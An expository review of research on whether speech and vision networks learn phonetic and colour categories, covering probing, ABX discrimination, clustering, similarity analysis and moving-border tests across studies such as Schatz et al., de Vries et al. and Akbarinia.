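A speech model receives a sound wave, with no letters in it and few gaps between words. Researchers who probe these models often look for phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish one word from another. "Rock" and "lock" differ only in their first sound, so /r/ and /l/ are separate phonemes in English. Japanese doesn't distinguish them, and Japanese adults often confuse the two sounds.

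A phonetic category is somewhat more concrete than a phoneme. The /t/ in "top" ends with a puff of air and the /t/ in "stop" does not, so one phoneme may cover two phonetic categories. Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) note in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* that usage varies, but the term always refers to units that last about as long as a vowel or consonant and cover sounds that differ slightly from one another. If one speaker repeats a word ten times, its middle vowel should fall into the same category each time.

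At 6 to 8 months, infants learning American English and infants learning Japanese distinguish /r/ from /l/ about equally well, but by 10 to 12 months the English learners are better at it. The usual explanation is that they have begun to sort sounds into the phonetic categories of English. This infers that infants have the categories because they can distinguish the sounds, just as one might infer that a network has a category because a probe can decode it. Schatz and colleagues built a model to test whether the infants' improvement requires phonetic categories.

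### Learning from raw speech

The training data were recordings of adults speaking American English or Japanese, with no transcripts and no marks to show where one sound ends and the next begins. Every 10 milliseconds, Schatz and colleagues described the spectrum of the recording with 39 numbers, which together make up a frame. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which treats the frames as draws from many overlapping bell-shaped clouds in a 39-dimensional space. The fitting procedure finds a weight π, a centre μ and a shape S for each cloud, and it also determines the number of clouds. For a new frame x, the model gives the probability that it came from cloud k:

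p_k = π_k N(x | μ_k, S_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, S_j)

Here N is the height of a cloud's bell curve at x. A Gaussian mixture's list of probabilities has the same role as a neural network's hidden state, so one can ask in the same way whether phonetic categories organise it.

Schatz and colleagues trained four models, one for each combination of language and speaking style. The models for read speech had about 19.5 hours of recordings from 96 speakers, and those for spontaneous speech had about 9 hours from 20 speakers.

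### The ABX task

To compare the models with infants, Schatz and colleagues needed a measure of how well a model tells two sounds apart. In the ABX task, A and X are two recordings of the same sound, such as /r/, and B is a recording of another, such as /l/. The model makes an error if its representation of X is closer to B than to A. With n recordings of the first sound and m of the second, the error rate is

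e = (triplets with X closer to B + ½ · triplets with a tie) / (n(n − 1)m)

The final score averages this with the error rate for the reverse case, in which A and X come from the second sound. A score of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance. Suppose a model places two recordings of /r/ at 0 and 2 on a line, and one of /l/ at 3. When X is the recording at 0, it is closer to the other /r/, which is correct. When X is the recording at 2, it is closer to the /l/, which is an error. The error rate when A and X are both /r/ is therefore 50%.

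Schatz and colleagues compared recordings only if they came from the same speaker and had the same neighbouring sounds, as in "boot" and "beet". Because recordings differ in length, the researchers aligned each pair in time before measuring the distance. Unlike training a probe, the ABX task uses no labels for training, so there is no chance to memorise them.

The models showed the same native-language advantage as infants. The model trained on the matching language was better at distinguishing 81.7% of 1,295 sound contrasts. Matching the speaking style helped much less, with an advantage for 60.1% of contrasts. Like Japanese-learning infants, the models trained on Japanese were particularly poor at distinguishing English /r/ from /l/, but not at distinguishing the first sounds of "wet" and "yet", which served as a control. This difference appeared after only one hour of training data and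 grew with more.

A low ABX error rate does not require categories. The ring of hues has none, yet if A and X are drawn at random from one 60° band and B from the next, the error rate is only 8.3%. An error occurs when X is closer to B than to A, which happens in 1/12 of cases. X must lie near the shared border, and A must lie further away on the other side of X. Rotating the borders does not change the error rate. Schatz and colleagues therefore examined the model's units separately from its discrimination scores.

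### Three tests of the learned units

They ran three tests, each based on a property that phonetic categories should have. First, they compared the number of clouds with the number of phonemes in the language. Second, they measured how long each cloud stayed active, meaning how long its probability was the highest. Third, they took ten recordings of the same word and counted how many different clouds were active at the centre of its middle sound. To allow for small errors in locating the centre, they could replace the active cloud with any other that was active within 46 milliseconds of that point, if this lowered the count.

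| Test | Expected of phonetic categories | Gaussian mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | roughly the number of phonemes | 10 to 20 times as many |
| Duration of activity | about one phoneme | about a quarter of a phoneme |
| Units for ten repetitions, same speaker | one | about two |
| Units for ten repetitions, ten speakers | one | about three |

A phoneme in the read speech lasted 92 milliseconds on average, so a typical unit was active for only two or three frames. Schatz and colleagues gave the same tests to a phoneme recogniser trained on transcripts. It reliably assigned the ten repetitions to one category, which shows that the recordings were not at fault. They conclude that the Gaussian mixtures had not learned phonetic categories.

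The count and the duration are strong evidence for this. The third result is weaker because two or three units out of several hundred is still fairly consistent, although the correction for timing was generous. All three tests also treat each unit separately, so they don't show whether a group of units together covers one phoneme and stops at its borders. If so, a probe could recover the phoneme by adding up the group's probabilities.

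### Categories that nothing reads out

Schatz and colleagues argue that even if phonetic categories were implicit in a representation, this would not be enough to show that infants have learned them. For example, a continuous space with no discrete units might still separate sounds much more sharply at the border between two categories than elsewhere. One would also need a plausible mechanism by which later mental processes could read the categories out, and evidence that infants use it.

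A probe is a read-out mechanism, but the researcher builds it with labels that the learner never had. A successful probe shows that someone could read out the category, which is less than Schatz and colleagues require. Their requirement is close to Harding's criterion of Use. It is arguably too strict for the claim about organisation, since a space with sharp separations at phonetic borders would be organised by phonetic categories even if nothing read them out. But their requirement concerns what infants have learned, and it seems reasonable for that claim.

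Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) re-examine the evidence from infants in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* The paper is by four of the five researchers who built the Gaussian mixture model, so it is not an independent assessment. In a common experiment, an infant hears one sound until it loses interest, and the experimenter measures whether it looks longer when the sound changes. An infant can succeed just by noticing a difference. In a second kind of experiment, infants learn to turn their heads when a sound changes to a different category, and they keep doing so with new speakers. This looks like better evidence for categories, but at first the infants also respond to changes of speaker or pitch. They do this less as the experiment continues, so they may be learning during the experiment which differences matter.

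Feldman and colleagues distinguish three effects that researchers attribute to category knowledge:

- a sharp border between the labels that people give to a gradual series of sounds;
- a peak in discrimination near that border;
- better discrimination along some acoustic dimensions than along others.

Only the last of these clearly develops in the first year. Children's labelling becomes sharper between the ages of 3 and 7, and in some cases later. The peak is closest to the idea that phonetic categories organise an infant's perception, but the evidence that it develops in the first year is mixed. English-learning infants aged 1 and 4 months already have a peak along voice onset time, the delay before the vocal folds start to vibrate, which helps to separate /b/ from /p/. But nonhuman animals have it too, and a meta-analysis found no evidence that it sharpens during the first year. One study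 of French-learning infants, however, found a change between 4 and 8 months in the direction that category learning would predict.

Feldman and colleagues propose that infants first learn a perceptual space, in which some differences between sounds grow and others shrink, and only later divide it into categories. Similarly, stretching one part of the ring of hues would make the hues there easier to tell apart without creating borders. Feldman and colleagues do not claim to have refuted early category learning, and they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet that infants learn a perceptual space. The preprint *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* reports growing scepticism about the traditional view, because there is little evidence that infants know the categories.

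### Probes and similarity analysis on untrained networks

Several groups had trained probes to recover phonemes from neural networks for speech, but Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) report in *Analyzing analytical methods* that none of the studies they reviewed had also probed an untrained network. They probed untrained versions of three networks. The first was a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, designed to transcribe speech. The second was a recurrent network designed to match photographs with spoken captions. The third had nearly the same recurrent architecture but was designed to transcribe the captions. After training, the transformer got 2.6% of words wrong on clear recordings, and the recurrent transcriber got 24.4% wrong on its captions.

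The study compared probes with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that requires no classifier. For many pairs of inputs, it measures how similar their hidden states are and how similar their labels are. The score is the correlation r between the two. A probe can use only a few directions in the hidden state, but this method compares hidden states as a whole, so it is closer to a test of how they are organised.

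Chrupała and colleagues applied each method at two scales. At the local scale, they used the hidden state for a single moment. The probe named the phoneme at that moment, and the similarity analysis checked whether two moments with the same phoneme had similar hidden states. At the global scale, they averaged the hidden states over a whole utterance. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in it, and the similarity analysis compared utterances by their strings of phonemes:

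similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

The edit distance is the number of phonemes one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. "Rock" and "lock" have three phonemes each and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The local probe did almost as well on untrained recurrent networks as on trained ones. Each recurrent layer mixes the current input with traces of recent input, and even random mixing can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to decode. An untrained transformer combines information from all moments at once, so its hidden states are close to random and depth does not help. Training therefore clearly improved the local probe's results for the transformer. The local similarity analysis gave low correlations for both trained and untrained networks. Chrupała and colleagues suggest this may be a statistical side effect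 of correlating with a label that is nearly always "different".

At the global scale, both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks. Part of this large gap arises because averaging an untrained recurrent network's hidden states over time leaves a vector close to zero, which contains little information. The gap therefore does not show that global methods measure phonemes better.

The network trained on photographs raised a further problem. Captions of similar photographs tend to use similar words, and so have similar phoneme strings. A high correlation might therefore reflect what the captions are about. Chrupała and colleagues predicted the similarity of the strings from the similarity of the photographs, then measured how much the error fell when they added the similarity of the hidden states:

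R² = (error with photographs alone − error with both) / error with photographs alone

The hidden states still contributed substantially in the upper layers. Conditional probing similarly measures what a hidden state adds to a baseline.

They recommend running every analysis on an untrained network as well, using more than one method, and using global methods alongside local probes. They write that if they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that training has little effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

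### Phonemes during pretraining

Most recent research concerns self-supervised speech models, which learn from recordings without transcripts. During training, they predict something about hidden stretches of audio from the rest of the recording. wav2vec 2.0 picks out the true hidden stretch from a set of alternatives. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) predicts a cluster number for each hidden frame. These numbers come from k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by assigning each one to the nearest of K centres.

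Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained both models from scratch on 960 hours of English speech. They saved copies during training and probed every layer of each copy. The scores below are F1 values for the best layer. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

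| Label | After 100 steps | HuBERT, end of training | wav2vec 2.0, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Border between two sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| High or low pitch for the speaker | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Position of stress in a word | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

After 100 steps a network has learned very little, so the first column is almost an untrained baseline. The probes could already find the boundaries between sounds fairly well, because the sound wave itself usually changes there, but they could not identify most phonemes. As Tanibata and colleagues note, the phoneme score had more room to rise, since guessing among 38 options is rarely right. Even so, pretraining produced most of the phoneme information that the probes could decode. This agrees with Chrupała and colleagues' result for the local probe on the transformer,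 and HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are also mostly transformers.

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, studied six such models trained on Dutch. They found that different levels of linguistic structure emerge at different times and layers, partly depending on how abstract they are relative to the sound. Tanibata and colleagues extend this account to pitch and stress.

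The location of phoneme information also depended on the training targets. HuBERT's training has two stages. The first uses clusters of simple spectral measurements as targets, and the second trains a new network on clusters of the first network's hidden states. After 250,000 steps of each stage, phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 of 12 in the first network and layer 9 in the second. The stages differ only in their targets, so the targets must have caused the shift. A linear probe showed the same shift, so the shift does not come from extra capacity in the probe.

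### Features with continuous strength

Phonologists describe each speech sound by a set of features. The sounds /b/ and /p/ are both made with the lips, but /b/ is voiced, meaning that the vocal folds vibrate, and /p/ is not. The pair /d/ and /t/ differs in the same way. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether such features are directions in the hidden states of speech models. If voicing is a fixed direction, then

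h(b) ≈ h(p) + h(d) − h(t)

where h is the average hidden state over a recording of the sound. They tested 19 features in recordings from 96 languages. An analogy succeeded if the sum on the right was more similar to recordings of the target sound than a random different sound was, but less similar than another recording of the same sound.

| Representation | English analogies that held (%) | Analogies that held in 95 other languages (%) |
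|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92 | 93 |
| HuBERT | 94 | 45 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61 | 39 |
| MFCC | 19 | 19 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are baselines that use standard descriptions of the sound spectrum. All three networks had learned only from English, but 68% of the analogies in the other languages included a sound that English lacks. The criterion is fairly lenient, because /p/ alone may be more similar to /b/ than a random sound is. But the baselines usually failed it, so the networks must have arranged the sounds more regularly than they are arranged in the input.

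Choi and colleagues then changed the strength of a feature. They computed a voicing direction v by subtracting the average for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones, and added λv to the hidden states of a sound, with λ from −5 to 5. A separate network, trained to turn WavLM's hidden states back into audio, produced the altered sound. Increasing λ for /b/ made the voicing start gradually earlier, without suddenly switching on at any value. For all eight features they tested, the acoustic measurement changed steadily in the expected direction, although adding more of a feature had little effect on some sounds that already had it. They conclude that the models encode these features as continuous directions and not just as categories.

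If that is right, the space is more like the ring of hues than a set of boxes. A probe can place a border between /b/ and /p/ along the voicing direction, but it could also place one elsewhere. The experiment does not quite prove this, because natural recordings could still form two tight groups with a gap between them, and the network that produces the audio might fill the gap smoothly when an edited hidden state falls inside it. The edits are also weak evidence about whether WavLM uses this information, because the changes appear in the output of a separate network and not in WavLM's predictions. Choi and colleagues add that they tested only one system of phonological features and one network for producing audio.

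### Neighbouring sounds in one hidden state

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), the same team, Choi, Yeo and colleagues, examined how a single hidden state encodes neighbouring sounds. They took the hidden state at the centre of each sound and computed separate directions for whether the previous, current and next sounds were voiced. These directions were nearly perpendicular, as were those for other features, so WavLM can encode "the previous sound was voiced" and "this sound is voiced" separately in the same hidden state. The directions were shorter for more distant sounds, so the current sound affected the hidden state most and sounds two places away affected it least.

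As the recording moved from one sound to the next, the hidden states shifted from aligning more with the direction for "the next sound is voiced" to aligning more with the direction for "the current sound is voiced". On average, this switch happened at the border that human annotators had marked. Choi and colleagues infer that the network divides speech into phonetic segments rather than just using a window of fixed length.

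This result suggests that WavLM tracks units about as long as a phoneme, whereas the Gaussian mixture's units were active for only a quarter of one. However, Tanibata and colleagues could decode the borders between sounds after only 100 training steps, so a network can track borders without identifying the phonemes they separate. The WavLM result also complicates the invariance test, because two hidden states for the same vowel will differ if its neighbours differ, even if the part that represents the vowel is the same in both. Whether the network treats them as the same sound then depends on which part of the hidden state one examines, and a trained probe automatically picks out the part that helps it identify the vowel.

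### Mandarin tones in context

In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern distinguishes words. "Ba" can mean "to take" with a low third tone and "father" with a high falling fourth tone. A third tone starts higher after a syllable that ends on a high pitch, which makes it sound more like a fourth tone. Listeners compensate, so they are more likely to hear an ambiguous syllable as a third tone when the preceding syllable ends high.

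Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 does the same. They altered the pitch of recorded syllables to create series of 14 steps from the fourth tone to the third, and presented each step alone or after a first, second or fourth tone. One version of the network had learned only from 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin. The other had received further training on 178 hours with transcripts. For each syllable X, they measured how much closer its hidden state was to the fourth-tone end of the series than to the third-tone end:

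sim(X, T4) = 1 − D(X, T4) / (D(X, T4) + D(X, T3))

Here D is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A value of 0.5 means X is equally close to both ends. If the network compensates, the same syllable should score lower after a tone that ends high.

The network trained only on audio showed no such effect at any layer. The version trained on transcripts showed a small one in its later layers, but its pattern differed from that of human listeners. Linear probes distinguished the two tones with up to 99% accuracy on ordinary syllables. On the altered syllables, the probes showed some compensation with both versions, including the audio-only one. But the probes failed on syllables presented alone, and with the network trained on transcripts they mostly output "fourth tone" whatever the pitch.

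Kirby and colleagues attribute the compensation to the labels, which enter either through the transcripts or through the probe. They warn that high probe accuracy shows only that the categories are "accessible" in the hidden states. Their case is clearest for the network trained without transcripts, where the similarity measure and the probe used the same hidden states and only the probe was trained on tone labels. But the similarity measure uses the whole hidden state, which also reflects the speaker, the consonant and the vowel, so it might miss compensation in a small part that a probe can isolate.

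Kirby and colleagues trained the probes on syllables from whole utterances but tested them on short clips, which may explain the failure on isolated syllables. The result for tones may also not apply to phonemes in general. Kirby and colleagues note that de Heer Kloots and Zuidema had earlier found an effect of context on ambiguous sounds between /r/ and /l/ in a wav2vec 2.0 model trained without transcripts. Tone may be harder to learn in this way because many other things, such as the speaker's voice and the intonation of the sentence, also affect pitch.

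### Clusters that match phonemes

Evidence from clustering seems to support the view that speech models organise information by phonetic category. Algorithms such as k-means do not use phoneme labels, so a match between their clusters and phonemes cannot result from training a probe. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) reports such a match for 250 clusters of WavLM's hidden states. In a table of clusters against phonemes, most high values lie along the diagonal, which indicates that individual clusters specialise in individual phonemes. Similar-sounding phonemes also tend to share clusters.

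In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR. These models convert sound into 640 discrete units as part of their training. For each of about 40 phonetic categories, they counted how often each unit occurred and computed the entropy of that distribution. The entropy would be 0 bits if a category always corresponded to the same unit. The average was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0, equivalent to a random choice among about 16 equally likely units (2^3.97). For XLSR, which used far fewer of its units, it was 3.52 bits, equivalent to about 11. No category had an entropy of zero, so they call the units "sub-phonemic events".

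These findings can be reconciled because they concern different directions of the mapping. The entropy measures how many units a phoneme is spread over, and the diagonal pattern shows how well a unit predicts its phoneme. A phoneme could be spread over 16 units that no other phoneme uses. In practice, phonemes probably do share some units. Feldman and colleagues note that the units in models of this kind are typically much finer than phonetic categories and often do not fit inside them.

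Even if each cluster fit inside one phoneme, that would be weak evidence that phonemes organise the hidden states. With 250 clusters and about 40 phonemes, there are roughly six clusters per phoneme. The same proportion on the ring of hues would give 36 clusters of 10° each for the six colour bands. If each cluster is assigned to the band that covers most of it, about 92% of hues end up in the right band even in the worst case, when every border between bands runs through the middle of a cluster. Small clusters can approximate almost any set of unbroken regions, so they would match rotated bands about as well as the original ones. Matching each cluster with a phoneme also requires labels.

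How the units group together is more informative. Abdullah and colleagues measured how different two phonetic categories are by comparing their distributions over units, p and q, with the average of the two, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no units. It correlated with the number of phonological features that differ between the categories, at 0.63 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.61 for XLSR. The correlation was stronger among vowels (0.77 and 0.80) than among consonants (0.47 and 0.43). This may be partly because both models grouped sounds such as /w/ and /l/ with the vowels. Phonologists class these sounds as consonants, but they resemble vowels acoustically. At least in this case, the units matched the acoustics more closely than the linguistic classification.

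The evidence suggests that self-supervised models arrange speech by phonological similarity, and that training contributes a great deal to this arrangement. It is less clear whether the hidden states have borders where phonemes do. We would expect the analogies and the gradual changes in voicing if the models encoded continuous features, which a probe or a listener then divided into phonemes. As with the ring of hues, deciding between these possibilities would require comparing phonemes with equally coherent categories that have different borders.

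## Colour categories in vision networks

The spectrum of light is continuous, but people see a rainbow as a few distinct bands. A network trained on photographs might divide colours in a similar way. An ordinary probe cannot show whether it does, because it can fit borders wherever the researcher's labels put them. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by giving a probe labels for only a few narrow strips of the hue scale and letting it classify the hues in between. The position of the borders therefore depended on the network's hidden states.

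The idea comes from research on animals. In 1971, Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colours to one of three samples and then showed them new colours. When the training colours changed, the pigeons still switched from one sample to another at about the same hues.

### The moving-border test

De Vries and colleagues used ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 kinds of object. They removed its output layer, kept all the other weights fixed and trained a new output layer to name colours. The new layer only takes weighted sums of the network's last hidden state, so it is a linear probe.

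The training pictures showed the word "color" on a grey background. The word's hue came from one of several narrow bands, which were evenly spaced around the hue scale and covered 20% of it in total. The probe was trained to identify the band. de Vries and colleagues then tested the probe on 100 hues from the whole scale, with 60 pictures of each, and recorded its most common output for each hue. A border lies wherever this output changes. They then moved all the bands slightly along the scale, trained a new output layer and located the borders again. They did this for 150 positions of the bands and for every number of bands from four to nine, for a total of 900 probes.

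If the hidden states formed an even ring, each border would fall halfway between two training bands and move with them. If the network had categories, the probe would extend each label to the rest of the category its training band came from, and the borders would stay in place when the bands moved.

Most of the borders stayed roughly in place. Across all 900 probes, borders clustered at seven or eight points on the hue scale, and a simple peak-finding program found seven. The resulting categories are narrow between red and yellow and widest around green.

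### How stable are the borders?

Some borders moved more than others, so de Vries and colleagues needed a measure of the whole pattern. For every pair of probes with seven bands, they found how far one probe's answers had to be shifted along the hue scale to best match the other's. If the borders move with the bands, these shifts should be spread fairly evenly between −7 and 7 hundredths of the scale, since seven bands lie about 14 hundredths apart. If the borders stay in place, most shifts should be close to zero.

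De Vries and colleagues compared the shifts with two simulations. In the continuous simulation, the borders moved exactly in step with the bands. For the categorical simulation, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to name the seven categories they had found, then gave it the same test. The shifts in the original, object-trained network overlapped by 74% with the categorical simulation and by 48% with the continuous one. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two simulations also overlap each other. The original network differed significantly from both simulations. They attributed its difference from the categorical simulation to noise, since a network trained directly on colour categories should represent them more cleanly than one trained on objects.

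The hidden states could also be continuous but unevenly spaced. Suppose they lie on a line that starts at position 0 for hue 0°, and position rises by 1 per degree of hue, except between 40° and 50°, where it rises by 4. Training hues of 15° and 75° then have positions 15 and 105. A simple probe puts the border halfway between them, at 60, which is the position of hue 45°. If the training hues move to 25° and 85°, their positions are 25 and 115, and the border is at 70, or hue 47.5°, so a 10° shift in the training hues moves the border by only 2.5°.

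This imaginary network has no sharp categories, but a border between 40° and 50° fits its hidden states better than a border elsewhere. The 74% overlap is therefore good evidence that some ways of dividing the hue scale fit ResNet-18 better than others, but weaker evidence that the network treats all hues between two borders alike.

### Other ways of finding the borders

In people, categorical perception means that two colours look more different if a category border lies between them. Researchers often measure it with reaction times. Networks don't have reaction times, so de Vries and colleagues measured how quickly their network learned.

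They began with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, they took two narrow bands of hues from every category, just inside its two borders, and trained a new output layer to give both bands the same label. Training lasted only three passes through the data, so a set scored well only if the network learned it fast. A misplaced set would group hues from both sides of a real border, which should slow learning. An evolutionary algorithm kept the ten best sets, made 90 new ones by recombining borders from good sets with small random changes, and repeated this for 40 generations. Over 12 runs, it settled on borders close to those from the first test, except between green and turquoise, where the first test had not shown a sharp peak either.

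The search used the number of borders from the first test, seven, but not their positions. In the reviews eLife published with *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, Bevil Conway suggested letting the algorithm find the number as well. de Vries and colleagues replied that it would always choose as few borders as possible, because a probe with a single category is never wrong. The search is therefore evidence for where the borders are, but not for how many there are.

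Two further experiments used more complicated pictures. In the first, the probe classified the colour shared by three words in a picture that also contained two words in random colours and a randomly coloured background. It made the fewest errors when the training hues came from the middle of each category, and usually made more as they moved towards the borders. In the second, the probe learned to recognise 14 kinds of coloured-in doodle, such as a strawberry, a dog and a submarine. Each object had its own narrow range of hues, with two objects in every colour category. After training, the probe still recognised an object when its hue changed within the category, but in most cases accuracy fell steeply once the hue crossed a border. The probe must have relied on shape to tell apart two objects in the same category.

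To compare the network with people, de Vries and colleagues gave ten observers, two of whom had co-written the paper, a similar task on an iPad. The observers saw a coloured ring and tapped whichever of seven coloured discs looked most like it. Each observer completed 1,225 trials, judging 35 hues with each of 35 sets of discs. Their category borders also stayed in roughly the same places when the discs changed. As in the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and widest around green. The observers' borders agreed with one another far more than expected by chance. The plots show a resemblance between the people and the network, but the researchers did not quantify it.

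None of these experiments shows that ResNet-18 uses colour categories to recognise objects. A second reviewer objected that all the experiments depend on retraining the last layer, and hoped for more direct evidence. A more direct test would keep the original output layer, edit the hue information in the hidden state, and check whether the network's outputs change more when the edit crosses a colour category border than when it stays within a category.

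### The hue scale, the photographs or the task?

Conway worried most that the categories might be "baked into color space". A network receives each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, which define a point in a cube. At full brightness and saturation, the hue scale runs along six edges of this cube, and only one of the three amounts changes along each edge. For example, green rises between red and yellow, and red falls between yellow and green. The path turns a corner at each of six hues, so the scale is uneven before the network processes it. Perceived brightness also varies, since pure yellow looks much lighter than pure blue.

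de Vries and colleagues tested both explanations. To remove brightness as a clue, they added ten grey words of random brightness to each picture and varied the background. The borders shifted slightly, but the pattern was similar. They also replaced the hue scale with a circle inside the cube, which has no corners. With the original pictures, the borders became noisier, and with varied brightness they matched those on the original scale. The corners are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

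The network's colour borders might also come from the photographs. Some hues are much more common in ImageNet than others, and a network might place its borders at the rare hues. De Vries and colleagues collected the strongly coloured pixels from 535,497 ImageNet pictures and sorted their hues into seven clusters with k-means. Many, but not all, of the cluster borders lay near the network's borders. They conclude that image statistics probably influence where the network's borders fall.

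They then changed what the network had learned, partly at the reviewers' request:

| Network | Result of the moving-border test |
|---|---|
| Trained to name objects | about seven fairly stable borders |
| Trained on the same images to tell natural scenes from man-made ones | some stable borders, but no human-like division of the hue scale |
| Trained on objects, with a random hue shift in every image | no clear borders, and answers that do not follow the hue scale |
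| Untrained | noisy answers that follow the hue scale, with a slight tendency towards stable borders |

The scene network was trained on the same photographs, so the photographs alone do not guarantee human-like colour borders in the last hidden state. De Vries and colleagues infer that colour categories help with recognising objects. But the scene network had only two possible answers, and it may have discarded many kinds of detail that a network with 1,000 answers has to keep. The difference between the networks could therefore come from the subject of the task or from its difficulty.

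Results in the paper's appendices complicate this account. The borders were already visible after the first stage of the object-trained network, which fits the idea that they come from image statistics at least as well as the idea that they come from object recognition. Deeper versions of ResNet and four networks with other designs gave broadly similar borders, but VGG19 did not, although the reply to the reviewers describes colour categorisation as prevalent in all the designs. De Vries and colleagues also trained probes on hues close to the edges of the categories. In this test, the border between cyan and blue was among the less stable, although it was the most stable in the main test. Sometimes the probes' answers on the far side of a category became noisy while the border stayed in place. The researchers concede that the network's colour categories may be weaker than people's.

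Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, show how much structure the colours of natural scenes contain without any task. They simulated the responses of the eye's three types of cone to more than 100 million pixels. They then looked for a few directions a₁, …, a_m such that each colour x is close to a sum of them with few non-zero weights sᵢ, by minimising

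½‖x − Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ, with every sᵢ ≥ 0

The method's loss has one term that penalises errors and another that keeps the weights small. With six directions, the method found red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. These directions do not mark the borders between colours. With five directions, the method found only three hues, so the result depends on how many directions the researchers chose. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a network could learn human-like colour structure from its images alone.

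### Twenty-eight networks and a simple baseline

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) followed up the study that Akbarinia had co-authored, using a test that needs no colour labels for training. A linear classifier learned to find the odd one out among four pictures that differed only in colour. In each round of the test, two pictures had the colour being tested, and the other two had the best examples of two categories, such as red and orange. If the classifier picked the red picture as the odd one out, orange won that round. After rounds with all 28 pairs from eight categories, the tested colour was assigned to the category with the most wins.

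The two networks trained on ImageNet agreed with people's categories for up to 76% of colour samples. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, reached 89% in the same test and 95% when it chose between phrases such as "This is a red shape". But a baseline that put each sample in the category whose best example had the closest amounts of red, green and blue reached 68%, the same as the ImageNet version of ResNet-50. The best examples come from people, and they determine much of the result in any space where similar colours lie close together. However, when Akbarinia counted only confident answers, the baseline's accuracy fell to a third, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

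He also tested 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks with the same images. Their best scores ranged from 16% to 82%. Networks trained on semantic tasks scored highest, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as finding edges or reproducing the image, scored close to chance. Scene classification was one of the successful tasks, so human-like colour categories are not specific to object recognition. This seems to conflict with the result from the earlier scene-trained network, perhaps because that network had only two answers to choose from.

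The studies also had different results for the first stage of a network, where de Vries and colleagues found borders and Akbarinia found no categorical effect. In his test, agreement with people was highest in the middle layers. But the methods measure different things. A network can have stable borders where people have none, and it would then pass the moving-border test but fail a comparison with human categories.

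### Graded categories in eleven image encoders

People's colour categories overlap, so a dark pinkish red can be partly red and partly pink. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, therefore compared networks with COLIBRI, a model of human colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories.

Igali and Shamoi tested eleven image encoders, all vision transformers that turn a picture into a vector, on 330 standard colour samples shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres. For each encoder, they computed 1 minus the cosine similarity of the vectors for every pair of samples, which gives a matrix with 330 · 329 / 2 = 54,285 distinct pairs. They built a second matrix from the samples' memberships in the 86 categories. As in the similarity analysis of speech networks, the score is the correlation between the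 two matrices, here a rank correlation ρ.

Such a correlation does not yet say anything about categories. Red and orange have similar memberships, but they also look alike, so an encoder that only tracked how different two colours look would score well too. Igali and Shamoi therefore made a third matrix from distances in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distance reflects how different two colours look. They then removed its contribution with a partial correlation:

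p = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml ρ_fl) / √((1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²))

Here m is the encoder's matrix, f is the matrix for the fuzzy human categories and l is the matrix for CIELAB. Suppose ρ_fl is 0.6. An encoder with ρ_mf = 0.6 and ρ_ml = 0.5 has p = 0.3/0.69 = 0.43, so it shares some structure with human naming that visual distance doesn't explain. An encoder with ρ_mf = 0.45 and ρ_ml = 0.75 has p = 0, because visual distance accounts for all of its agreement with human naming.

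The table gives results for five of the encoders on the shaded spheres.

| Encoder | Training | ρ with human categories | p, visual distance removed | Rand index | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | fill in hidden parts of images | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DINOv2-base | images without labels | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| CLIP-B | match images with captions | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
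| ViT-L | name objects | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| OpenCLIP-L | match images with captions | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

MAE-large keeps most of its agreement with human colour categories when visual distance is removed, while OpenCLIP-L loses all of it. The difference is smaller on flat patches, where p is 0.40 for MAE-large and 0.16 for OpenCLIP-L, so OpenCLIP-L's complete loss of agreement depends partly on how the samples were drawn.

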